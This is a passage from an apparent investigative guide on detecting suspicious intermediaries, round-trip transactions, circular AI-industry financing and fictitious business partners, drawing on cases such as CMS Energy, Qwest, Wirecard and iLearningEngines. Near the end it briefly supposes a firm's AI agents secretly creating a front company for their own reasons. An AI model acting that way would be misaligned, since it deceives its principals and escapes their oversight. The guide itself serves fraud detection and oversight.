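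**Shared addresses and officers.** Company registers may show that Halvane shares a director with the foundry, or an address with a relative of Company A's purchasing manager. Of the five checks, this one comes closest to identifying who benefits. It also produces false alarms, because thousands of unrelated companies can register at one agent's address, and a declared subsidiary normally shares officers with its parent. An undisclosed shared director is much stronger evidence than a shared address.

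### Telling ordinary reasons from suspicious ones

Each ordinary reason for using an intermediary has a suspicious counterpart that leaves much the same shipping record:

| Ordinary reason | Suspicious counterpart | Check that best separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry hands its smaller customers to a distributor | A front takes a margin on one customer's orders | Other customers: did they move to the same distributor at the same time? |
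| The trader pays the foundry at once and gives Company A time to pay | An insider overcharges Company A | Markup, compared with the cost of credit, and shared officers |
| The trader combines several suppliers' goods in one container | The trader adds an extra invoice but no service | Other suppliers: do their goods arrive in the same shipments? |
| A factory in a lower-tariff country does real work on the goods | A company there changes only the label | Capacity to make the goods |

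If Halvane borrows at 10% a year and lets Company A pay after 90 days, the credit costs it about 2.5% of the price. A 4% markup would cover that and leave a little for administration, but a 25% markup would need an explanation other than credit.

Suppose Halvane registered in May, has six employees, imports no metal or machinery, and sells only to Company A at a 4% markup. The registers show no shared officers. Halvane is almost certainly not making the housings, and its markup is consistent with that of a trader that provides credit or handles paperwork. The housings are still Indian, and the trade is lawful if Company A declares them as Indian. An outsider normally can't check how Company A declared them, because its customs declaration is confidential.

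### Services and software

These tests work poorly for services and software. They depend on customs officers recording the same product twice, with a code, a weight and a date, but a software license or consulting contract crosses a border without any of these. Statistics on trade in services use broad categories, so a mirror gap for "computer services" could involve many kinds of transactions. The capacity check is weak too, because a real software company can sell a great deal with few workers.

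If Company A began buying cloud software through a reseller instead of directly from the developer, shipping records would not show the change. Filings or websites might name the reseller, but they rarely give both the price it paid and the price it charged, so the markup usually stays unknown. The reseller's age, officers and other customers are still worth checking.

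## Finding circular deals and round-trip transactions

In a circular deal, money or goods leave a firm and come back to it, directly or through other firms. The deal is a round-trip transaction if the firms report more sales than they really exchanged.

Suppose Company A invests $100 million in Brenholt, a young maker of warehouse robots. Brenholt then buys $90 million of sensors from Company A, which made them for $40 million.

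| Effect on Company A | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for Brenholt's shares | −100 |
| Cash received for sensors | +90 |
| Cash spent making the sensors | −40 |
| Change in cash | −50 |
| Reported revenue | 90 |
| Reported gross profit | 50 |

Company A reports a gross profit of $50 million while its cash falls by $50 million. The accounts still balance because the company now owns shares that cost $100 million. If its other sales stay at $400 million, its revenue rises by 22.5%.

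Such a deal can be lawful and sensible. A supplier may know a young customer's prospects better than a bank does, and if Brenholt's robots sell well, the shares could be worth more than Company A paid. If Brenholt fails and the shares become worthless, Company A has lost $50 million overall. The reported sales are misleading from the start if Brenholt had no use for the sensors, or if the same sensors would have sold for $60 million elsewhere. In the second case, Company A has reported $30 million of its own investment as revenue.

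### Searching for loops

An investment and a purchase usually appear in different records, so a map of only customers and suppliers would miss this loop. The analyst needs purchases, investments and loans on one map, with arrows pointing in the direction the money moves. The maps so far have used arrows from provider to receiver, which would hide the loop because Company A provides both the capital and the sensors, so both arrows would point away from it. Guarantees need a separate label because the guarantor normally pays only if the borrower doesn't.

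Software can then find strongly connected groups, which are sets of firms where following the arrows can take you from any member to any other. Every loop lies inside one of these groups, so the analyst can ignore firms outside them. The software then lists the short loops within each group, usually of two to four firms.

Longer loops quickly become too numerous to check. Suppose links among N firms are placed at random, each with probability p. There are about N^k ways to pick k firms in order. This counts each possible loop k times, once for each starting point, and all k links in a loop exist with probability p^k. The expected number of loops is therefore about (Np)^k / k, where Np is the average number of outgoing links per firm. With an average of 38, as in Hungary, that gives about 720 loops of two firms, 18,000 of three and 520,000 of four. The real number of two-firm loops is much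 higher, because firms trade in both directions far more often than they would by chance.

Amounts and dates narrow the list of loops. A loop can carry no more money than its smallest link. If Company A pays a power company $3 million a year and the power company buys $40,000 of sensors, at most $40,000 could have gone around the loop, and the two firms would almost certainly have traded anyway. Brenholt's loop could have carried $90 million. If its order came 17 days after the investment, the timing would be another reason to look closely. The analyst should also check that a false merge didn't create the loop.

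### Why large firms form loops by chance

Firms with many partners end up in loops without anyone planning it. If links are placed at random but each firm keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links, the chance that one firm pays another is roughly the payer's outgoing links times the receiver's incoming links, divided by the total number of links. The table applies this formula to a network of 1,000 firms and 5,000 links.

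| Links of each firm | Chance that one pays the other | Chance that each pays the other |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in, 5 out | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 40 in, 40 out | 32% | About 1 in 10 |

If two companies each have eight times as many links, a two-way connection between them is about 4,000 times as likely. A loop between two giant companies is therefore much weaker evidence than a loop between two small ones.

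A suitable null model shuffles who is connected to whom but keeps each firm's number of incoming and outgoing links. The software picks two investments or two purchases, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with links from A to D and from C to B. After thousands of these swaps, it counts the loops in the shuffled map. If 1,000 shuffled maps average nine loops each, and 150 of them contain at least 12, then finding 12 loops in the real map is unremarkable.

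Even a real excess of loops can have an innocent explanation, because companies tend to invest in industries they know, which are often the ones they sell to. The test also doesn't identify which loops are shams.

### Power trades that canceled out

Some of the clearest official findings on round trips concern electricity. The SEC's *CMS Energy Corp. and Terry Woolley* (2004) is a settled order against a Michigan energy company, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. CMS's trading division simultaneously bought and sold the same amount of power at the same price with the same partner. The first such trade, in July 2000, covered 10 million megawatt-hours for $380 million and was about 1,000 times the size of a typical power trade. A standard agreement let the two firms offset what they owed each other, so no power or cash changed hands. CMS still recorded $380 million of revenue and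 $380 million of expenses.

By the third quarter of 2001, CMS had overstated its revenue by $5.2 billion, including $4.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2001, which was 36% of its revenue for that period. The overstatement did not affect net earnings. The division rose from 56th to 18th in the industry by trading volume. It had wanted a place in the top 20 because its chief executive believed that some municipal buyers dealt only with prominently ranked firms.

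Outsiders could see some of this at the time. In August 2001, a trade publication noted that Reliant was the counterparty for about 90% of the division's power sales. CMS also reported that revenue rose 126% in the first quarter of 2001, from $1.83 billion to $4.13 billion. Without $1.2 billion of round trips, the rise would have been 60%. The division's chief executive had previously run Reliant's trading operations, which outsiders might have found by searching officers' careers.

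The trader responsible tried to hide the pattern by splitting trades across different delivery regions and slightly different prices. After the press reports, the division found a second partner and traded more than 25 million megawatt-hours with it in November 2001. A search for purchases and sales that match exactly would miss the split trades. It is safer to add up what each pair of firms bought from and sold to each other in a quarter and compare the totals.

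CMS's auditor initially accepted the revenue from the first trade, believing it was a one-off. In October 2001 the auditor told CMS to record such revenue only if both parties bore credit and performance risk, ownership of the commodity passed to the buyer, and the parties actually paid the full amounts. CMS still included the trades in its next quarterly report. The power trades would fail these conditions, but Brenholt's purchase could meet all three, because Brenholt received real sensors and paid for them in cash, and the conditions don't address where the buyer got the money.

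In a separate case, the SEC found that Reliant's round trips in 1999 had added more than $1.4 billion to both its revenue and its expenses. The round trips began with $364 million of natural gas trades with another company, Cokinos Energy.

### Swaps of telecom capacity

Telecom companies used a version of the round-trip deal that could raise reported profit as well as revenue. According to the SEC, managers at Qwest, an American carrier, saw demand weakening in 1999 and tried to meet their revenue targets by starting to sell long-term rights to use the company's fiber network. When demand for those rights fell too, Qwest turned to swaps, in which it and another carrier bought capacity from each other.

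Suppose two carriers each sell the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million. If each counts its sale as revenue immediately but spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and $5 million of cost in the first year. Their payments cancel out, yet both look far more profitable. A swap can still be a real exchange if each carrier needs the other's routes. An outsider could check whether each carrier used the capacity it bought or sold it to its own customers.

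The SEC also alleged that Qwest had presented one-time sales of capacity and equipment as recurring service revenue. In its case against former executives, the SEC put the fraudulently recognized revenue at over $3 billion. In its complaint against the company, it put the figure at nearly $4 billion from 1999 to 2003 (Haley, 2004, *Qwest Settles Fraud Charges*). Both totals cover the whole scheme, so neither shows how much came from swaps. Qwest agreed to pay a $250 million penalty.

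### Circular invoices in tax records

Tax offices can search for loops in their own invoice records. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022) explains how Indian dealers use loops to hide tax evasion. A dealer sells goods to consumers without an invoice and keeps the tax. To confuse investigators, the dealer and its associates then invoice each other for sales that never took place, often through shell companies.

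The false invoices cost almost nothing in tax. Suppose three dealers invoice each other in a circle for 1,000 rupees each, taxed at 18%. Each owes 180 rupees on its sale and reclaims 180 on its purchase. The records show 3,000 rupees of trade, but the dealers owe no net tax.

In *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017) treated dealers as nodes and transactions as directed links. They ran their algorithm on records from the Indian state of Telangana that included the participants in a known circular trade. Such a test can show whether an algorithm finds a ring that investigators already know about, but not how many honest dealers it would flag in a whole tax register. Rings are probably rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber real finds, as they do with predicted links.

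Without invoices, outsiders can still look for loops among known links, but they usually can't see whether the same sum went all the way around.

### Financing loops in the AI industry

AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies have made deals that resemble Brenholt's but are far larger. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, invests in developers such as OpenAI. The developers buy its chips or rent computing capacity from companies that buy them. Unlike CMS's trades, the main deals are public, and the dispute is mostly about how much demand would exist without the financing.

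The announced amounts have often differed from the final ones:

| Deal | Early figure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, letter of intent, September 2025 | $30 billion of shares, early 2026 |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | $50 billion | $35 billion of it still conditional when the funding round closed |
| Nvidia's guarantee for an Ohio data center | About $250 billion, press reports, July 2026 | Signed in August 2026 with a cap of $105 billion |
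| Nvidia's financing platforms with six financial firms | Over $500 billion of other investors' money | Announced in August 2026, subject to final agreements |

Nvidia's finance chief said its $100 billion deal with OpenAI was still unsigned two months after the announcement (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). By February 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang was calling it "never a commitment" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*). Nvidia replaced the deal with a $30 billion stake (Tech Times, 2026, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*). The stake was part of a $122 billion funding round that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported as complete. $35 billion from Amazon depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological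 milestone.

An analyst who drew links from the first announcements would have mapped a $100 billion investment that never took place. Francis's online map of these deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, avoids this by drawing letters of intent as dashed lines.

OpenAI will lease the Ohio data center from a developer, SB Energy, for up to 20 years, and Nvidia will be the exclusive chip supplier for the initial phase (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Under its guarantee, Nvidia covers certain lease and power payments and part of the site's value if OpenAI defaults. On a map of payments, OpenAI's rent is an ordinary link to SB Energy, and Nvidia's guarantee is a link that depends on OpenAI defaulting.

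Nvidia says this is not circular financing because OpenAI will pay the lease. Its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that fast-growing AI developers lack the credit history to secure such sites alone, and that other tenants could take over the capacity if OpenAI left. Nvidia expects each generation of chips there to bring in roughly $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. This is a plausible reason to offer the guarantee, but it also confirms that Nvidia is supporting a customer's credit to win its own sales.

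If AI spending slows, Nvidia could lose chip sales while its investments also lose value, analyst James Kisner argues in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Investors shared some of that concern in July, when the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt reached a record 0.82% of the amount insured, or $82,000 for $10 million of debt. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the criticism "ridiculous", according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026).

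The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to judge underlying demand. A Federal Reserve report in November, summarized in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), notes that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral and also invest in the borrowers. Their exposure to a downturn could therefore be much larger than their balance-sheet liabilities.

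Published figures give a rough upper limit on how much of Nvidia's revenue its purchases of other companies' shares could have funded. It spent $58.1 billion on those shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026. Its revenue in the last two quarters of that period alone was $212 billion, combining Osmonbekov's figure for one quarter with Nvidia's for the other. Even if all the money had come back as chip orders, it would have made up less than 28% of nine-month revenue. Much of it surely didn't come back, because some recipients are suppliers and the recipients have other expenses.

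That limit doesn't cover sales that the financing made possible in other ways. An investment from Nvidia can help a customer borrow more elsewhere, and Nvidia had also given $118 billion in credit guarantees. In a November 2025 memo reported by The American Bazaar, Nvidia argued that its investments were a small fraction of revenue and that AI startups raised most of their money from others. The first point was stronger then, because Nvidia's spending on shares has since risen nearly twelvefold. In the first nine months of that fiscal year, it had spent $4.95 billion on shares, under 9% of its revenue in the third quarter alone.

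Michael Burry, an investor and prominent critic, replied that he was comparing Nvidia to Cisco, not Enron. This suggests he is more concerned about excessive investment than invented sales, since Cisco sold real equipment during the internet boom, while Enron became known for accounting fraud. Vendor financing, in which a seller funds its customers' purchases, is common in many industries (Fortune, 2025).

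Anthropic, another AI developer, has similar loops with Amazon and Google. PitchBook (2026) described the two companies as Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest sources of revenue. Both also supply Anthropic, which announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Some of the revenue may come from outside customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, so a shareholder's payment doesn't necessarily reflect its own demand.

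Even publicly announced links can be hard to measure. According to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's two largest computing deals appear in the suppliers' filings only within larger totals. A smaller deal with SpaceX is easier to measure because SpaceX's prospectus gives the price as $1.25 billion a month.

### Four questions to ask about a loop

| Question | CMS and Reliant | Nvidia and OpenAI | What to check for Company A and Brenholt |
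|---|---|---|---|
| Did an outside customer finally pay? | No | In part; future revenue has to support much larger commitments | Robot sales to unrelated warehouses |
| Was the price a market price? | The price hardly mattered, because the trades canceled out | Hard to verify from outside | What others paid for the same sensors and shares |
| Did the firms disclose the link? | Not until 2002 | The main deals, yes; some details, no | Reports of large customers and investments |
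| Would either deal have happened alone? | No | Disputed | Orders before the investment, and offers from other suppliers and investors |

The outside customer is usually the most informative place to start, if it is real. If unrelated warehouses bought Brenholt's robots, the sensors met a real need, even though Company A helped pay for them. If Brenholt still has most of the sensors in storage a year later, the sale looks much more like a way to raise Company A's revenue.

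It is harder to establish whether either deal would have happened alone, because outsiders can't observe what Brenholt would have done without the investment. The best substitute for that evidence is its earlier orders. If Brenholt was already buying $80 million of sensors a year, the investment may have changed little. If it had been buying $5 million, the analyst should look for another cause of the increase, such as a large new robot contract. The analyst can also compare Brenholt with similar robot makers that received no money from a supplier. It would also help to know whether independent investors bought Brenholt's shares at the same price without promising it any business.

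## Checking that a business partner is real

The searches for intermediaries and loops assume that the firms on the map exist and do the business attributed to them, but sometimes one doesn't. A supposed partner can be a name with no company behind it, a registered shell with no business, or a real company whose name someone has put on a false contract. The last kind is the easiest to miss, because the company will have a register entry, staff and published accounts. Investigators have exposed all three kinds, usually by combining several routine checks.

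### Wirecard's payment partners

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large revenues from firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. In 2019 the Financial Times visited the listed addresses of several partners in the Philippines. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Investigation Questions the Nature and Soundness of Wirecard Asian Partnerships*, the newspaper found that two of them, PayEasy and Centurion, shared an office with a bus rental company owned by a former Wirecard associate and his wife. It also found that ConePay's registered address was the home of a family of 13 who had never heard of the company.

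The bus company's owner explained the connection to PayEasy by saying that commuters used it on the buses, and a small payments firm might well rent part of another company's office. It is harder to explain why ConePay's address was a family home, since on paper the firm appeared to do substantial business.

In April 2019 the Financial Times (FT), citing an internal spreadsheet, reported that three partners had brought in just over half of Wirecard's 2016 revenue and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. In October it published the names of 34 customers that Wirecard's records attributed to one partner. Eight had shut down before the 2017 payments recorded under their names, and another 15 told the FT they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that each of the 34 names was a label for hundreds of genuine merchants.

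An outsider could hardly disprove that, so the case moved inside. Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG, which worked on the case for six months. The results, in KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), show which kinds of evidence a false business can supply:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Register entries | All three partners were registered companies |
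| Partners' own accounts | KPMG obtained accounts for all three, though not for every year |
| Names behind the 34 labels, 2016–2018 | Wirecard never supplied them |
| Customers on a 2019 list | 32 of 33 were in company registers |
| Transaction data for December 2019 | Over 200 million records, matching the partners' statements to within 0.017% |
| Payments into accounts at Wirecard's own bank | €85 million, verified |
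| Payments into trust accounts | About €1 billion, with no bank statements |

About 92% of the partners' supposed payments went into the trust accounts. The trustee, an outside firm that held the money, had confirmed only total balances. It ended the relationship in late 2019 and then stopped answering questions. A new trustee took over, with accounts at two other banks.

KPMG then visited a branch of one of these banks, where an employee said on March 4, 2020 that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. The account statements named only the new trustee, so KPMG wanted written confirmation directly from the department that normally handles such requests. The pandemic delayed this, and KPMG had only scans of letters addressed to Wirecard's auditor. It concluded that it could not say whether the revenues from 2016 to 2018 existed.

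Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the partner revenues as verified to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had said nearly the opposite in its report about the evidence it was given.

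In June, Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts (The Jakarta Post, 2020). On June 22 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing from the trust accounts, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority. The employee's assurance and the scanned letters had been worthless as evidence. The head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering secretariat told Wright (*Wirecard*) that none of the money had entered the country's financial system and that both banks denied the relationship.

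In September 2026 the presiding judge in the Wirecard criminal trial in Munich said there were no indications that the partner business had existed, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others stole the profits. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

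### Sino-Forest's intermediaries

Sino-Forest, a Canadian-listed timber company, reported buying standing trees in China and selling them through intermediaries, most of which it declined to name. In June 2011 Muddy Waters, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), accused Sino-Forest of fraud. The company denied this and set up a committee of independent directors. The committee had far better access than any outsider but still could not determine how the company was related to its intermediaries and suppliers.

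Sino-Forest's sales were hard to check because the intermediaries were supposed to pay its timber suppliers directly, so no receipts appeared in its bank accounts. An auditor could examine contracts and confirmations, but these came from the same small group of companies whose independence was in doubt.

The Ontario Securities Commission issued its findings in *Sino-Forest Corporation (Re)* (2017), six years after the accusation. It found that the company and four executives had defrauded investors by overstating timber assets and revenue, according to iNFOnews' *Sino-Forest defrauded investors and misled investigators, OSC rules*. The commission's *Reasons and Decision on Sanctions and Costs* (2018) lists undisclosed control of related companies and a deceitful documentation process among the elements of the fraud. By then, the successor company had valued the standing timber in question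 at nothing.

Establishing this took a 188-day hearing with 22 witnesses and more than 2,000 exhibits. The panel dismissed the fraud allegation against a fifth executive, Simon Yeung, but found that he had misled investigators. A court upheld the findings against the other executives in June 2019 (Ontario Securities Commission, *Court dismisses appeal by former Sino-Forest executives*, 2019).

### Luckin Coffee's bulk buyers

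At Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, outsiders exposed inflated sales without first identifying the fake buyers. An anonymous report that Muddy Waters circulated in January 2020 drew on more than 11,000 hours of store video and about 25,000 customer receipts. Its investigators counted customers, compared the totals with Luckin's reported figures, and concluded that the company had greatly inflated the number of items sold per store. Luckin denied the allegations, but two months later it announced that an internal investigation had found fabricated transactions.

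The SEC alleged in a December 2020 complaint that Luckin had used connected companies to create more than $300 million of false retail sales, and had inflated its expenses by more than $190 million to conceal them. Luckin paid a $180 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

A company that invents a customer often invents a supplier too. Without fake expenses, the invented sales would make the company look implausibly profitable, and it also needs a source of money to pass off as the customer's payments. An analyst who finds a fictitious customer should therefore look for a fictitious supplier, and vice versa.

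### iLearningEngines and its unnamed partner

The most recent of these cases began almost entirely with public records. iLearningEngines, an American company that sold AI training software, listed on Nasdaq in April 2024. The company said in its prospectus that an unnamed "Technology Partner" both resold its software and provided most of its services. In 2023 the partner collected $389.4 million for the company, or 92.6% of its revenue, and charged the company $388.2 million, a difference of only $1.2 million. When the SEC asked whether the partner was a related party, the company said it wasn't.

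Hindenburg Research's *iLearningEngines*, a short seller's report from August 2024, followed the partner through a series of records:

1. The prospectus gave the date of the company's main agreement with the partner, July 1, 2019. An exhibit to a bank loan mentioned an agreement with the same title and date, and named the other party as Experion Technologies, a Dubai company.
2. An archived page from February 2020 on the website of an Experion affiliate listed iLearningEngines' chief executive as its American contact, at the executive's home address.
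3. Indian company records showed two senior iLearningEngines employees as directors and shareholders of Experion's Indian affiliate. Records from the United Arab Emirates showed that the brother of another senior employee owned 45% of the Dubai affiliate.
4. iLearningEngines claimed $138 million of Indian revenue for 2022. Its only Indian subsidiary reported $853,471 for the year to March 2023, or 0.6% of that.

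The first three steps are strong evidence of an undisclosed connection. The fourth is weaker by itself, because Indian customers might have signed with the American parent or with the reseller. Hindenburg Research said it suspected, based on all of this evidence, that most of the revenue was fake. It stood to make money if the shares fell, and they fell by more than half. The company filed for bankruptcy that December.

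In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged the former chief executive and finance chief with fraud. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that sham customers and contracts accounted for at least 90% of 2023 revenue, and that money sent to supposed customers came back. It also alleges that the defendants sent a lender a false contract confirmation after the short seller's report. Employees or their relatives often signed contracts while posing as customers' executives, according to Townhall's account of the charges. Carrier Management (2026) reported that officers had arrested both men. Because an indictment is an accusation, the map should record Experion's shared officers as documented and the fake revenue as alleged.

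The four cases reached an official answer at very different speeds, if they reached one at all:

| Company | Public accusation | Admission or collapse | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckin | January 2020 | April 2020 | SEC settlement, December 2020 |
| Wirecard | 2019, with others earlier | June 2020 | Verdict due January 2027 |
| Sino-Forest | June 2011 | Bankruptcy protection, March 2012 | Findings 2017, upheld 2019 |
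| iLearningEngines | August 2024 | Bankruptcy, December 2024 | Charges, April 2026; no finding in them |

An official finding may take years, and an analyst who includes the link before then has to label it as disputed.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with records that can be read without the partner knowing and to contact the partner last, because a call can prompt the partner to take down a web page or change a director.

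| Check | What happened in these cases | What cheap AI tools change |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Wirecard's partners passed | Little. Registering a real shell was already cheap |
| Address | A family home; an office shared with a bus company | Little, though virtual offices are easy to rent |
| Staff | Partner's officers turned out to be the company's own employees | A lot. Profiles, photographs and career histories are easy to generate |
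| Website history | An old page named the wrong person as the contact | A new site is nearly free. An independent archive's copy from 2020 is hard to fake now |
| Shared officers | Indian and UAE records exposed the link | Little, though a stand-in director can hide it |
| Partner's own accounts | Wirecard's partners had them; iLearningEngines' subsidiary accounts contradicted its claims | A lot for a document the partner sends, much less for one filed years ago |
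| Confirmation of balances | False for Wirecard until the banks themselves answered | A lot, unless the request goes to the bank through independently found contacts |
| Direct approach | 15 of 34 supposed customers had never heard of the partner | A lot, for the same reason |

A register entry shows that someone created a legal entity. Wirecard's partners had register entries, as almost any shell company would, so checking for one only rules out invented partners that nobody registered. The registration date is more useful, as it is with new intermediaries.

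A shared address is weak evidence that a business partner is fake. iLearningEngines' official headquarters was in a suite shared with many other companies, and many honest small firms have the same arrangement. Premises too small for the claimed business are a better warning sign. Satellite images and street photographs can reveal them cheaply, although the pictures may be old.

Accounts are most informative when they were prepared by someone other than the source of the claim being tested, and for a different purpose. Companies have reasons to report high revenue to investors and low revenue to a tax office, and someone inventing sales may not want to pay tax on them. If a supposed supplier of $5 million of parts files accounts showing total sales of $300,000, either at least one of the figures is wrong or they cover different entities. The analyst should check whether they cover the same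 entity before concluding that either is wrong.

It also helps to ask how the partner pays. At Wirecard a trustee supposedly held the money, at Sino-Forest the buyers paid the suppliers, and at iLearningEngines the partner offset what it collected against what it charged. In each case large reported sales produced little or no cash in an ordinary bank account under the company's control. Offsetting is legal and common between firms that buy from and sell to each other, so it isn't a sign of fraud by itself. But when nearly all of a company's revenue arrives this way, there is no bank statement to confirm the sales, so the other checks matter more.

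### Forged replies

The most natural way to check a business partner is to ask it to confirm the relationship, but a forger can send the reply. A recent civil suit alleges that this happened to investment funds that lent money to companies linked to Bankim Brahmbhatt, a telecom executive. The loans were backed by money that telecom customers supposedly owed those companies. According to AltsWire, the lenders are seeking more than $500 million and allege that many, perhaps all, of these debts never existed. They also allege that emails purporting to confirm more than $26 million in debts came from internet domains that imitated those of real telecom companies.

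Professional checks had apparently missed this. NE Herald's *From NY to Mauritius*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Deloitte checked a random selection of customers when the lending began and that CBIZ, another accounting firm, later did annual audits. In July 2025 an employee of one lender, HPS, noticed that some of the email domains looked wrong. Investigators then asked BICS, a Belgian company and supposed customer, which said it had no connection to the emails, The American Bazaar reported.

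A forger can set up a lookalike domain without AI, but language models make it easier to fabricate the supporting material. A forger once had to write a website, invoices, staff biographies and months of correspondence, keep them all consistent, and write them in good Italian or Mandarin if the customer was supposed to be Italian or Taiwanese. A model can now do this for fifty customers about as easily as for one. Bad grammar and thin websites used to expose some shell companies, but an analyst should now expect a false partner to look professional and reply promptly.

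Consistency between records is not strong evidence that the transactions took place. If the judge in Munich is right, the 200 million closely matching Wirecard records described payments that hadn't happened. Two files from the same source will agree whether or not the events in them took place. The same is true of an invoice and a purchase order written by one person or one AI agent.

The most reliable checks use information that a forger doesn't control. An analyst who contacts a business partner directly should therefore find the contact details independently. Suppose a document names Norvik Telecom as a customer and gives an email address at norvik-billing.com. The analyst should ignore that address, find the switchboard number in Norvik's annual report from two years earlier, and ask for the accounts department. The analyst should also look up the domain's registration date. If someone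 registered it three weeks before the first invoice, it probably doesn't belong to the billing department of a 20-year-old company.

Banks don't disclose a customer's balance to strangers, so an outsider can't confirm it directly but can check whether someone independent has. In April 2020, a careful reader could see from KPMG's public report on Wirecard that no bank had confirmed the money directly to the investigators.

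Real companies also fail to answer. A large customer's press office may not know the name of a supplier that sells it $40,000 of parts, and many firms refuse to discuss suppliers at all. A statement that the customer has never heard of the supplier is strong evidence if it comes from the person who would have signed the contract, but almost none if it comes from a receptionist.

### How often outside accusations are right

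These are the cases where the method succeeded, so they can't show how often it works. They leave out frauds that nobody found and honest firms that someone wrongly accused.

The first group seems to be large. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002 as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients came under much closer scrutiny, so their hidden frauds were more likely to come out than those of other companies. The researchers used the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Their definition of fraud is much broader than fictitious partners, but the absence of a detected fraud clearly doesn't prove that a company is honest.

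The second group is harder to count, mainly because "borne out" can mean several things. A short seller's report typically makes a dozen claims, and some may be right while the central one is wrong. A regulator may settle without an admission of wrongdoing, or never investigate. A fall in the share price shows only that investors believed the report, or expected others to. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied pseudonymous attacks on American companies and found that prices tended to fall and then rebound sharply, alongside options trading that suggested manipulation. This is a reason to distrust anonymous accusations in particular, but it doesn't show how often named firms that publish their documents are right.

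Even an accuser with a good record can be wrong. In November 2012, the year after it exposed Sino-Forest, Muddy Waters attacked the accounts of Olam, a Singapore commodity trader, and predicted that the company would probably fail. Olam rejected the criticism. Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company and an Olam shareholder, backed a fundraising and led a takeover offer in 2014, and Olam didn't fail. Some of the accounting criticisms may have had merit, but deleting Olam's customers and suppliers from a map as probable inventions would have been a serious mistake.

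It is more practical to judge an accusation by its documents than by who made it. Hindenburg Research's claim about shared directors rests on register entries that anyone can look up. Hindenburg's motive doesn't change what those entries contain, but it could affect which ones the report left out.

### Company A's five young trading companies

Suppose the analyst runs these checks on the five new trading companies among Company A's partners. Four have plausible premises and other customers. The fifth, Pellridge Trading, has an address at a mail-forwarding office.

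We can estimate how much that should count, using invented figures because nobody has good ones. If 2% of young trading companies are fictitious, the starting odds that Pellridge is fictitious are 2 to 98, or 0.020. If 60% of fictitious companies and 15% of honest ones use such an address, the address is 0.60/0.15 = 4 times as likely if the company is fictitious. That raises the odds to 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%, so Pellridge is still very probably real.

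Now suppose the register shows that one of Pellridge's directors is also a purchasing manager at Company A, which has not disclosed this. If half of fictitious partners have such an undisclosed link, compared with 1% of honest ones, the odds that Pellridge is fictitious rise 50-fold, to about 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 80%. This record raises the odds far more than the suspicious address did. A two-month-old website would add little, because new companies have new websites and the starting figure already accounts for Pellridge's age.

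At 80%, asking directly is worth the risk of alerting someone. The analyst could take contact details from the filings of a manufacturer that Pellridge claims to represent, and ask the manufacturer whether it has ever sold Pellridge anything. If it says no, Pellridge is probably a front, and the purchasing manager is the obvious person to ask about it.

That would point to ordinary misconduct, as the published cases do. In each, investigators found or alleged that people had deceived other people, for money or to keep up a failing story. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can expose a false partner, but no evidence that a false partner indicates drift. If Company A's AI agents had created Pellridge for reasons of their own, the mail-forwarding address would look the same, and the register would still have to list a human director.

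## Measuring a firm's dealings with AI-run businesses

Two of Company A's 16 new partners disclose on their websites that they are AI-run, which makes them easy to count. The analyst still has to look for AI-run partners that don't disclose it, and then decide whether dealing with any AI-run partner is a reason to suspect drift.

### What exists in late 2026

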